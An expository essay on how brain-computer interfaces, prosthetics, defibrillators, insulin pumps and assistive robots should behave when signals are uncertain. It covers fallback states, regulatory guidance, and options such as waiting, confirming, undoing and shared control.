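A device that is rejecting commands looks the same as one that has received none, and a caregiver in the next room hears nothing from either. This makes it easy to overlook the need for somebody to notice the rejections. The user can usually tell that a command has failed, but may have no other way to let anyone know.

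How long the situation stays stable determines how many attempts the person gets. If harm begins after a time T and each attempt takes a time a, they can make about T/a attempts, rounded down to a whole number. If the device rejects each attempt independently with probability r, the chance that every attempt fails is

r^(T/a)

If a device rejects 20% of attempts, the chance that it rejects all ten of ten independent attempts is about one in ten million. If harm begins before the person can complete a single attempt, the device is certain to fail, however good its decoder is.

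### A wheelchair, a knee and a call button

A wheelchair steered by muscle or brain signals can endanger its user by stopping. If the decoder starts rejecting the user's signals halfway across a road and the chair stops, a car 100 metres away travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will reach them in about seven seconds. That is enough time for several attempts to restart the chair, but fear tenses muscles and shifts attention, so the user's signals may now look even less like the calm ones in the training data. A cautious decoder might therefore abstain most often when the user most needs it to act.

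Holding the last command would get a wheelchair user across a road, but on a pavement it could drive them off the kerb. At one metre per second, a chair that holds its command for three seconds travels three metres. Neither holding the command nor stopping is right everywhere, and the decoder's output contains no information about where the chair is. Sensors that help steer the chair could help. If someone is nearby, a lever that lets them release the brakes and push the chair could also help.

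A motorised prosthetic knee has to resist bending while the foot bears weight and bend freely while the leg swings forward. At a normal walking pace, it switches between the two about every half second. Its controller relies on measurements of load, angle and movement, and sometimes on muscle signals. If the controller withholds support because these signals don't clearly show that the foot has landed, the knee can buckle. The wearer cannot repeat the step and may not notice the problem until they fall.

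Locking the knee whenever the signal is unclear would cause a different accident, because the toe of a stiff leg can catch on the ground in mid-swing. If a designer had to choose one response for every moment, high resistance would usually be better, since people can stand and limp on a stiff leg. Some commercial electronic knees switch to high resistance when the battery runs out. A knee that also detected whether the foot was bearing weight could respond differently in each part of the step.

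An emergency call button can fail without alerting anyone. Ahmadi, Desain and Thielen (2024), in *A Bayesian Dynamic Stopping Method for Evoked Response Brain-Computer Interfacing*, argue that, apart from high overall accuracy, avoiding misses matters most for a brain-controlled emergency alarm. A speller can give up a little accuracy for speed, because the user or a language model can correct its mistakes. Their method weights false and missed actions separately, so a designer can set the balance for each use.

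The woman with the night-time call implant needed about a minute and a half per attempt, and roughly one in five attempts failed. If she had five minutes before a blocked airway became dangerous, she could make three attempts, with a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance that all three would fail. If she had only two minutes, she could make one attempt, with a 20% chance of failure. The 0.8% figure is optimistic because an unusually weak brain signal could spoil all three attempts.

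Lowering the threshold does not help if the battery is flat or the wireless link is broken. To detect these faults, the implant can send a regular signal to the caregiver's receiver, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. The caregiver can then tell a fault from a patient who is asleep. The alarm would not sound if a working decoder rejected a genuine call, so regular visits from the caregiver remain useful.

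### Devices that act without a command

Some implants respond to signals that people don't produce on purpose. These devices can err by giving a treatment the person doesn't need or by failing to give one they do. If the device misses a needed treatment, the person can't try again, because they never gave a command.

#### Defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a rhythm that could stop the circulation. An unnecessary shock is painful and frightening, but a person in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood, loses consciousness within seconds and usually dies within minutes unless someone or something restores a normal rhythm. Doing nothing meets none of the three conditions unless a bystander sees the collapse and can help.

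Modern defibrillators still deliver inappropriate shocks. Knops and colleagues (2020) followed 849 people in the PRAETORIAN trial. Over four years, 9.7% of those with a defibrillator under the skin had at least one inappropriate shock, compared with 7.3% of those with a lead inside the heart. In the UNTOUCHED study, Gold and colleagues (2021) reported a first-year rate of 3.1% for devices under the skin.

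Since a missed arrhythmia can be fatal, one might expect that a defibrillator should treat every doubtful rhythm at once. The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,500 people. One group had conventional settings and another had longer delays before treatment:

| Heart rate, beats a minute | Conventional delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | 60 seconds |
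| 200–249 | 1 second | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |

A third group's devices treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds.

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate treatment was 76% lower with the longer delays and 79% lower with the limit of 200 beats per minute. The risk of death was 55% lower with the limit of 200 and 44% lower with the longer delays, although the difference with the longer delays could have been due to chance.

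These results support waiting, but only for as long as the patient can tolerate the fast rhythm. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, and someone whose heart is beating 180 times a minute can often wait a minute to see whether it slows. At 250 beats a minute, the longer-delay setting allowed only 2.5 seconds. The participants had no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms, so the balance between the risks of waiting and treating may be different for people who have already survived one.

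Thøgersen and colleagues (2017) described patients whose modern defibrillators failed to treat life-threatening rhythms, and traced part of the problem to how the settings interacted with the way the devices count heartbeats. Such cases are hard to count because, while a defibrillator stores a record of each shock for doctors to review, a rhythm it failed to recognise may come to light only after the patient collapses.

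#### Brain stimulators

Responsive brain stimulators for epilepsy act much more readily. Electrodes in or on the brain record its activity, and the implant delivers a brief electrical pulse when it detects a pattern that may precede a seizure. Doctors deliberately set the detector to respond to many patterns that would never become seizures, so the implant may stimulate the brain hundreds of times a day or more.

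Suppose someone who has two seizures a week has a stimulator that acts 1,000 times a day, for a fifth of a second each time. At most two of its 7,000 weekly stimulations can coincide with the start of a seizure. A prosthetic hand that moved at the wrong time this often would be unusable. But the stimulation adds up to just over three minutes a day, and people generally cannot feel it, whereas a single missed seizure could cause a fall or a burn.

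Some stimulation that seems unnecessary may also be part of the treatment. In a trial of 191 people, seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% with an implant that did not stimulate (Morrell, 2011). Nair and colleagues (2020) found a median reduction of 75% by the ninth year among people who continued with the device. The growing improvement suggests that stimulation gradually changes the brain as well as interrupting individual seizures. But the long-term study had no untreated group, so changes in medication could account for part of the improvement.

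#### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjusts a pump every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause low blood glucose, which leads to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. This risk is a reason to stop the pump when it loses the glucose signal.

An insulin pump can safely stop only for a while. Pumps deliver fast-acting insulin in small amounts, so the body has no long-acting supply to fall back on. Without insulin, people with type 1 diabetes start to break down fat for energy. Within hours this can make the blood dangerously acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis, and someone who is asleep may not notice in time.

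*Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a trial protocol for children and adolescents, gives different responses for different problems:

| What happens | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| The glucose reading is lost, or the phone running the controller is out of range or stops working | Returns to a preprogrammed insulin rate within 30 minutes |
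| Glucose is at or below 4.3 mmol/L, or falling rapidly | Suspends insulin |
| The controller loses contact with the pump, but the sensor still works | Uses its own low-glucose feature, initially set to suspend insulin at 3.9 mmol/L or less |

The pump stops insulin when there is evidence that glucose is low and delivers an ordinary dose when there is no evidence either way. A prosthetic hand can instead stay still unless there is positive evidence of a command, because its wearer does not need a steady supply of movement.

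*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control combined with*, the protocol for another trial, also uses the 30-minute rule and explains that it limits the risk of delivering too little insulin as well as too much. Suppose the preprogrammed rate is 1 unit an hour, and the controller had raised it to 3 units an hour just before the sensor failed. If the pump stayed at the higher rate for half an hour, the person would receive 1 unit more than planned. Over an eight-hour night, they would receive 16 units more if the pump stayed at that rate, or 8 units less if it stopped. Returning to the preprogrammed rate avoids both extremes, although that rate cannot respond to a large meal or a long run.

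### Designing a fallback state

The pump's preprogrammed rate is a fallback mode, the term used in the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) for the state a device enters when it stops normal operation because it has detected a fault. The guidance covers devices that automatically adjust a bodily quantity, such as blood glucose or blood pressure, using measurements from the patient.

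Sometimes the right fallback state is "off". *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve in the ear. If its software fails, the device stops stimulating and issues a warning. If the voltage or current exceeds a limit, it cuts the stimulation power immediately without involving the microcontroller that runs the software, so a faulty program can't prevent the shutdown. Stopping works here because going without stimulation doesn't put the person in immediate danger.

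A machine that mixes oxygen and anaesthetic gas needs a minimum output as well as a maximum. The FDA guidance gives the example of keeping oxygen at or above 21%, roughly its share of ordinary air. This limit applies whatever the control algorithm calculates, so the mixture still contains enough oxygen for the patient even if the algorithm is badly wrong. The guidance also suggests limiting the total amount a device delivers and how fast the amount can change.

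#### Detecting the fault

A fallback state is useful only if the device enters it when it should. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* points out that clinical staff may spot a false sensor reading and ignore it, whereas a controller will accept the reading unless it can detect the failure. A sensor that keeps reporting a plausible but wrong glucose level is therefore more dangerous than one that stops reporting.

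*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reviews machines that control blood pressure with drugs. A brief loss of the pressure reading, an algorithm that overreacts to noise and a delayed command to the pump can all produce the same dangerous change in pressure, though each needs a different remedy. Good average control is therefore weak evidence of safety during a fault. The review recommends also assessing how a system detects faults, how it behaves as signals worsen, how it recovers and whether staff can take over safely.

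A fault is harder to define for a decoder. Rejecting one doubtful window of signal is normal, but a long run of rejections may mean that an electrode has slipped. If a prosthetic hand normally rejects 10% of attempts, and rejections are independent, the chance that it rejects all of a given five consecutive attempts is 1 in 100,000. A designer could treat such a run as a fault and switch the hand to direct control, which needs no decoder. However, attempts are hard to count, because a decoder that cannot interpret the signal may not be able to tell a failed attempt from a scratch.

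#### Handing over control

Many fallback states depend on a person taking over. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly that person can react, what training they need and whether they can reach the controls, and says that the fallback mode should not hinder them. It also warns that people who rely on automation may monitor it less closely and lose the skills they need to take over. For example, someone who has let a controller manage their insulin for five years may be out of practice when they have to do it themselves at three in the morning.

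In one of the FDA's examples, a sensor becomes disconnected from a machine that delivers a drug. The machine notifies the user and continues at a preset level. To let the user intervene, it should show how much drug it has delivered, the patient's recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. If an insulin controller had no record of a manual injection, for example, it might deliver a second dose for the same meal.

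Successful automation can also hide how ill a patient has become. A machine may keep blood pressure normal by steadily increasing the dose, so the pressure alarm never sounds. If the machine then stops, the pressure may fall quickly and surprise the staff. The FDA therefore recommends showing past and current doses, and warning the user when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected. A prosthesis could similarly warn its wearer when it has been rejecting signals for an unusually long time.

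### What standards and regulators require

For the details of fallback modes, the FDA guidance refers manufacturers to the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment*, Part 1-10 (IEC 60601-1-10, 2020). Its 2020 amendment also specifies what such devices must be able to log: the target, the controller's output, the quantity it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. The hazards determine how detailed the log must be and how long it must run. An investigator could then tell whether a pump stopped because of a low reading or a missing one.

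The standard covers controllers, such as insulin pumps, that adjust a quantity measured from the patient. A brain-controlled hand moves a motor instead of regulating the body, so it appears to fall outside both the standard and the FDA's closed-loop guidance. But the FDA says parts of its guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators and pacemakers, which may need additional precautions.

In May 2021, the FDA issued guidance specifically for brain implants for people with paralysis or amputation. The FDA asks manufacturers to ensure that no single component failure creates an unacceptable risk. For wheelchairs and prosthetic arms, the risk analysis should cover software hazards, including any that an update introduces. The guidance also addresses loss of signal, for example through a worn lead or interference with a wireless link. But it has no section on fallback states or unintended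 movement, so it gives manufacturers little specific advice on what a wheelchair should do when the signal disappears.

The guidance recommends studying these implants at home, because a laboratory may not reveal the same risks. It also recommends assessing whether caregivers have the time, attention and physical ability to help, which affects whether anyone will notice a silent device. However, its list of people to consider excluding from trials includes those who rely on a ventilator, as the woman with the call implant did. Manufacturers can justify different criteria, but a trial that followed the list would show little about how a missed call harms the people who most need one answered.

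The main documents have not changed recently. In 2026, the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still referred to the 2021 guidance, and ANSI, the American standards institute, listed the 2020 version of the IEC standard as the most recent. IEC had planned a second edition for after 2024. New US quality rules that incorporate the international standard ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026, but the FDA considers their requirements substantially similar to the old ones. Both FDA guidance documents are recommendations, so manufacturers can depart from them if they meet the legal requirements another way.

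The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess by law. This would cover a trained decoder in a brain implant. A wristband sold only for controlling a computer is not a medical device, so it would not be high-risk under this rule.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". An insulin pump that halted completely would not stay safe for long, so its manufacturer would have to define a safe state that keeps insulin flowing.

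The Act originally set August 2027 for these requirements to start applying to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. The next month, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the requirements would not apply directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current law before relying on either date.

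### One second, one minute, one hour

To test whether inaction is safe, a designer can divide the device's use into phases and ask what harm doing nothing would cause in each phase after one second, one minute and one hour. The entries below are plausible worst cases if nobody intervenes.

| Phase of use | One second | One minute | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor on an unsent email | None | Annoyance | Lost time |
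| Hand holding a cup, grip maintained | None | Inconvenience | Wearer cannot free the hand |
| Wheelchair in a living room | None | Annoyance | Missed medication or toilet visit |
| Wheelchair in a road | Little | Collision | Serious injury or death |
| Knee giving no support in mid-step | Fall | Untreated injury | Worsening injury |
| Call button during a blocked airway | Distress | Severe distress | Death |
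| Pump delivering no insulin | None | None | Glucose starting to rise |
| Defibrillator during ventricular fibrillation | Little | Unconsciousness | Death |

The kind of protection that can work depends on how soon serious harm begins. If it begins within a second, as it can with a prosthetic knee, there is no time for another attempt or an alarm to help, so the device needs an automatic response already in place. If it begins within a minute, the person may be able to try again or use a simpler control, such as a switch. If it takes longer, the device can call someone, provided they will arrive in time.

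An alarm for a broken link protects the person only if help can arrive in time. Suppose a caregiver's receiver checks the link to a call button every 30 seconds and sounds an alarm after two missed checks. The caregiver might hear the alarm a minute after the link fails and need another two minutes to reach the room. If a blocked airway becomes dangerous after five minutes, this leaves two minutes to clear it. If the caregiver lives ten minutes away, they would arrive too late, and the person needs another way to get help.

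A one-hour test is also too short for some devices. An insulin pump that stops for an hour may do little harm, but one that stops at bedtime can cause an emergency by morning. The designer should extend the test to the longest time the device might plausibly go unattended.

Any action that would replace inaction needs the same comparison. Continuing forward for one second might get a wheelchair out of the road, but continuing for a minute would take it 60 metres. A fallback can therefore change over time. For example, the chair could slow down over a few seconds and then sound a horn.

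Finally, the device has to tell the phases apart. A knee can measure whether the foot is bearing weight, but a wheelchair without cameras or a map can't tell a road from a living room. If the device can't distinguish two phases, it will enter the same fallback state in both, so the designer has to choose a state that is tolerable in either or add a sensor that distinguishes them.

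## Waiting, asking, undoing and sharing control

A device can do something between obeying a person and ignoring them, as a wheelchair does when it slows down before it stops. Engineers have built several such middle options that sometimes do better than abstaining, contrary to an assumption behind the argument for inaction by default. A device can collect more signal before deciding, accept a weaker signal on a second attempt, or stay locked until the person switches it on. It can also ask a question, reverse an action after taking it, or carry out part of the movement itself. Each option takes time or attention, and most need a person who can respond.

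### Waiting for more signal

Ahmadi and colleagues developed a method that balances false and missed actions by changing how long the device waits. They tested it on recordings of 12 people using a speller with 36 characters on a screen. Each character flickers in its own pattern, and the brain's visual response follows the pattern of the character the person is looking at. The software predicts the response to each character and scores how well the EEG matches each prediction. The scores are of little use after a tenth of a second, but the right character's score gradually rises above the others as the signal accumulates.

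At each check, the software works out how much more likely a character's score would be if the person were looking at it than if they were looking elsewhere. If F is the harm from a false action, M the harm from a missed one and N the number of characters, it selects the character when

likelihood ratio > (N − 1) × F/M

Otherwise it waits and checks again. The N − 1 accounts for the low chance that any one character is right before the software has received any signal. The rule is another form of the earlier one, p > F/(F + M), but the device now applies it repeatedly.

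With 36 characters, the ratio has to exceed 35 if a false action and a missed one are equally bad, and 315 if a false action is nine times as bad. If each extra second of signal makes the ratio ten times larger, the device would reach 35 after about 1.5 seconds and 315 after about 2.5, so the extra caution adds about one second per letter.

Each person had completed 108 trials of 4.2 seconds. A higher cost ratio generally made selection slower and more accurate, but for one participant it lengthened the wait with hardly any gain in accuracy. The new method's precision, the share of its decisions to select that were correct, reached 0.75. Precision stayed just below 0.2 for an older method based on the gap between the top two scores. For another older method, based on how far the top score stands out from the rest, the paper gives the best precision as 0.44 in one place and 0.32 in another.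 These figures count decisions at every check within a trial. When accuracy was measured as the share of letters typed correctly, the new method tended to be slower than the older ones at the same accuracy.

A device cannot wait forever, so Ahmadi and colleagues' software has a time limit, after which it can either select the most probable character or discard the trial. Discarding the trial is abstention after a delay. If the software instead guesses a character when the person has looked away from the screen, the speller will type a letter they never chose.

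The method can also require less evidence for common letters, although Ahmadi and colleagues tested it only with all characters equally likely. If all errors counted equally, a letter that makes up 12% of text would need a likelihood ratio of about 7, and one that makes up 0.1% would need 999. Requiring less evidence for common letters would speed up typing, but noise would also be more likely to produce an "e".

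Waiting works best when the person can keep producing the signal and the problem is noise, which averages out over time. If someone's grip-and-twist signal fits two commands equally well, another two seconds of it won't show which one they meant.

### Making the second attempt easier

Many gestures end too quickly for a device to collect more signal, but people usually repeat a gesture that fails. Bi-level thresholding, which Katsuragawa and colleagues studied, uses this repetition. A movement that passes only the looser of two thresholds counts as a near miss, and a second near miss with the same gesture within three seconds triggers the command.

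In an earlier offline test of the technique, a strict threshold alone recognised 25% of gestures on the first attempt and another 10% on the second. The two thresholds together recognised 95.3%.

In Katsuragawa and colleagues' test with a simulated recogniser, 36 people walked while making five gestures with a phone, such as flicking it to the left. In one group, the fixed threshold and the bi-level version both needed 70 attempts to complete 50 gestures:

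| Attempts needed | Fixed threshold | Bi-level thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35 gestures | 30 gestures |
| Two | 11 | 20 |
| Three | 3 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 0 |

Across all groups, participants rated their workload at 29.2 out of 100 with bi-level thresholding and 34.3 with the fixed threshold. Twenty-two preferred the bi-level version, seven the fixed one, and seven had no preference. In the group with the lowest success rate, the bi-level version failed every first attempt and accepted every second one, yet seven of the 12 people preferred it. Long runs of failures seem to bother people more than the total number of failures.

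Repeated failures also changed how people moved. After one failure they tried again, but after several they held the phone differently, changed the angle or shook it to "reset" recognition. With a real decoder, these changes could make recognition worse, because each one may take the signal further from the training data.

The experiment did not measure false actions. Suppose everyday movement produces a near miss in 2% of five-second periods. A device that acted on every near miss would then act falsely about every four minutes. If it required two near misses in a row, and they were unrelated, the chance would fall to 0.04% per period, or one false action about every three and a half hours. (Katsuragawa and colleagues give 40 minutes for the same example, apparently because they counted periods as seconds.) But accidental movements are often related, as when someone scratches twice in a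 row, so the real rate would be higher.

### An on-switch

A device can also ignore every command until the person unlocks it. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, with an implant that decodes imagined speech. They recorded brain activity from four people with severe speech impairments and found that imagining a word produced a weaker version of the pattern produced by trying to say it. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, a decoder limited to number words output numbers that tended to rise as they counted, although nobody had told them to count in words. A speech implant might therefore output something its user meant to keep private.

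The team solved this with an imagined keyword, "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because people would rarely use it otherwise. One participant, a woman with ALS, imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The software was supposed to produce text only after detecting the keyword, and it responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

After the keyword unlocked the device, the word error rate was 43%, with a vocabulary of only 50 words. A lock prevents false actions while the person is not using the device, but it does not prevent decoding errors while they are using it.

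Forty sentences without the keyword are also too few to show how often the device would unlock by accident. Even if none of them had unlocked it, the true rate could be as high as 7%, or 14 accidental unlockings for someone who silently thought 200 sentences in a day. The language model treated sentences with and without the keyword as equally likely, which matched the test. In daily life the keyword would be much rarer, so the model would detect it too often.

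An on-switch adds at least one command to each use, the burden that Mason and Birch objected to. If the device stays unlocked for a whole conversation, the person can unlock it once for many sentences, but their private thoughts are unprotected while it is unlocked. For implants that decode attempted speech, Kunz and colleagues propose training the network to treat imagined speech as silence. This worked well on recordings and would require no keyword.

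### When a question is worth asking

If a headset detects what may be a gesture by its wearer, it can display "Take a photo?" and wait for an answer. The designs in *XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* differ in what happens if the person does not answer, which matters a great deal to someone who cannot respond in time.

Whether to ask at all depends on what an answer costs the person. Call this cost Q, and assume for now that the answer is always right. If p is the probability that the person wants the command, the expected costs are:

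Acting: (1 − p)F

Abstaining: pM

Asking: Q

With F = 9, M = 1 and Q = 0.5, the device should abstain when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94, and act when p is higher. If Q is above 0.9, asking never has the lowest expected loss.

If the person using a brain-computer interface has to answer questions through the decoder, saying "yes" may take as much effort as repeating the command. In that case, if a missed action only means repeating the command, Q is about 1, and the device does better to abstain and let the person try again. Questions make more sense when answering is easier than repeating, or when one answer settles a long task.

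The answer may also be wrong. Suppose a decoder makes 100 guesses, of which 80 are right, and asks the person to confirm each one:

| How the person answers | Right actions | Wrong actions | Right guesses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Through the same decoder, which reads 80% of answers correctly | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Through a separate signal, read correctly 98% of the time | 78 | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

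Asking through the same decoder prevents 16 wrong actions but blocks 16 right ones, and the user also has to answer 100 questions. The table's figures depend on errors in the guess and in the answer being unrelated. If a slipped electrode makes the decoder classify rest as a grip, and a grip means "yes", the device will treat rest as confirmation of its wrong guess.

A separate signal avoids much of this trouble. The woman with the call implant used mouth movements as such a signal until they became hard to read.

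### Robots that ask for help

The case for asking is stronger for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, because one answer can direct several minutes of work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software keeps those above a cut-off. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

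For example, someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.1, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. The designer sets the cut-off with a conformal method, which used 400 labelled examples in these experiments. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

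In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. Over 50 trials, the robot succeeded 74% of the time, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials. The model's unaided plan was right in 41% of trials, so the robot must have asked unnecessarily in at least about a third of them. A competing method, tuned to the same success rate, asked in every trial.

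Ren and colleagues' guarantee of success assumes that people answer faithfully and that the robot can carry out whatever step they choose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the second assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then compares the descriptions with the instruction. If several outcomes fit, the robot asks a question. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks the person to steer the arm and later learns from the correction.

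One of Yuan and colleagues' instructions was to put a block in the hole on the speaker's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, a model might choose one without accounting for the possibility that the speaker is left-handed. They therefore have the model list what the speaker might mean before it judges the movements. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not work as well, and in some versions it led the robot to ask almost every time.

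On real tasks with a cup and a block, asking questions raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15% compared with a version that did not check its confidence, though each success rate comes from only 20 trials. People also had to steer less. In the cup task, they steered for about 6% of the movement, compared with 10% if they chose when to step in and 16% if the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. The 6% figure counts each question as a single step of steering, however long the person took to answer.

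Other recent planners are designed to ask fewer or better questions. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes a planner that separately assesses whether the instruction is clear and whether the robot is likely to succeed, since asking the person helps only when the instruction is unclear. The planner in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also uses indirect cues to what the person intends, so it doesn't have to ask about everything. *AmbiK* (2025) is a collection of ambiguous kitchen instructions for testing such methods. Its review of earlier work includes a version of KnowNo that accounts for how risky a wrong choice would be.

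Designers should not count on a language model to ask for clarification unless it has a rule like KnowNo's. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place pieces according to sometimes ambiguous instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text. The later GPT-5.5 asked in only 6.2% and 8.8%, respectively. Almost all the questions named the piece in doubt, so the models were able to ask good questions.

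### Undoing the action

A device can also act on its best guess and reverse the action if the person reacts as though the guess was wrong. People's brains respond within about half a second when they notice an error, including one made by a machine. These responses, called error-related potentials, are visible in the EEG and don't require the person to give a deliberate command.

In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain-Computer Interaction*, Ferrez and Millán (2008) looked for error-related potentials in five volunteers who watched a simulated interface respond correctly or incorrectly. Their classifier recognised 79.2% of the errors and 83.5% of the correct responses.

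Whether that is good enough depends on how often the device is wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 actions, with the device reversing every action the classifier flags:

| Device's own error rate | Wrong actions reversed | Wrong actions left | Right actions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The error detector has to improve as decoders do. With the less accurate device, the undo feature reverses slightly more wrong actions than right ones, but with the more accurate device it reverses four right actions for every wrong one, and most users would probably turn it off.

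Peacock and colleagues (2022) found in *Gaze as an Indicator of Input Recognition Errors* that people's gaze after a selection can also help reveal whether they intended it. A headset with an eye tracker could combine gaze with other signals, and gaze may remain usable when a person's muscle signals are poor.

A device can undo only some of its actions. A speller can delete a letter, but if a prosthetic hand drops a glass, the glass falls about 1.2 metres in the half second the wearer's brain takes to respond, so closing the hand again would not help.

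Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying its effect. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", so the user can still cancel it. Similarly, a prosthetic hand holding a glass could start to open slowly and reach full speed only if the command persists. The wearer would have a chance to stop an unintended opening before the glass slipped, but every intended opening would take a little longer.

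### Sharing control

Instead of choosing between acting and abstaining, a device can follow the person's signal while adding some help of its own. In shared control, the software estimates what the person is trying to reach and blends its own movement with theirs:

movement = (1 − a) × person's command + a × device's command

The device raises a, the weight given to the software's command, as it becomes more confident about the goal. Suppose someone's decoded signal would move a robotic arm 30 degrees to the left of a cup, while the software would move it straight there at the same speed. With a = 0.5, the arm moves 15 degrees to the left of the cup. With a = 0, the software gives no help. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the right amount of help depends on both the robot's confidence and the individual user.

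Confidence about the goal has the same weakness as a closed-set classifier's confidence in a gesture. If the software has only a cup and a phone as possible goals, and the person reaches past the cup for a pen, the cup may get a high probability because the phone fits worse. The arm will then pull towards the cup while the person tries to steer away from it.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that finds the known goal that best fits a person's input, then estimates how well that goal explains the input. If the goal explains it poorly, the robot reduces its help and gives control back to the person. It can then learn the new goal from what the person does. In a user study, this method worked better than earlier ones when the person's goal was new to the robot, and it still performed well when the goal was familiar.

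Here the robot abstains from assisting, but the arm keeps following the person's signals. If the person can manage without help, this is a better fallback than stopping, but someone with a weak brain signal may not be able to.

*Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by a team led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows how much such users can depend on assistance. A man with paralysis used EEG to control a cursor and a robotic arm, with software that inferred his goals and helped him reach them. With this help, he hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his unassisted rate. He could also use the arm to move blocks to new positions, which he could not do alone. If the software encountered an unfamiliar goal and handed back control of the arm, he would probably be unable to finish the task.

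Strong assistance can also hide a weak signal, much as a language model can produce a fluent sentence from noise. An assistant that is good at picking up blocks may pick one up neatly even if the person wanted a different one. Replacing the person's signal with random noise would show how much the assistant achieves alone. With four blocks, the assistant should pick the intended one about a quarter of the time by chance, so only success above that level is evidence that the person is choosing.

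### Choosing an option

| Option | Time it adds | What the person has to do | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Up to a few seconds | Keep producing the signal | Brief gestures, signals that stay ambiguous |
| Easier second attempt | One repeat | Repeat the movement promptly | Accidental movements that repeat |
| On-switch | One extra command | Produce the keyword | Emergencies |
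| Asking | One answer | Notice the question and answer reliably | No separate signal for the answer |
| Undoing | None before acting | Notice the error | Irreversible actions |
| Sharing control | Usually none | Keep steering | Goals the software does not know |

A device has the most freedom to act on weak evidence when its action is easy to cancel. If time is also short, it can act at once and let the person or someone else correct a mistake. For example, a call button could ring a caregiver's phone on weak evidence, and the caregiver could then check by asking the person. This works only if false calls are rare enough that the caregiver keeps answering.

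Waiting or asking is safer when an action is irreversible but not urgent. For example, someone sending an email can take two seconds to confirm it. If an action is both irreversible and urgent, as with a prosthetic knee, only an automatic response is fast enough.

Some of these options can be impractical for people with a limited capacity to respond. Someone who needs a minute and a half to produce one command cannot usefully confirm it with another. Waiting requires less effort from them, because the device can gather evidence during the attempt they are already making. An undo based on error-related potentials also needs no extra command, but the person has to be awake and able to perceive what the device did.

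As long as staying still is safe, plain abstention remains the best choice for much of the day, because most unclear signals in the idle state do not come from attempted commands. If a prosthesis detected 30 doubtful signals an hour while its wearer watched television and asked about each one, it would interrupt the wearer every two minutes. Sharing control would not help either, because there is no goal to assist.

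Abstention is also hard to improve on when a false action could do lasting harm and the person can easily try again. If a prosthetic hand holding a full glass receives an unfamiliar signal and keeps its grip, a wearer who did want to let go loses perhaps a second. A question would take at least as long to answer, and undoing the release would come too late to save the glass.
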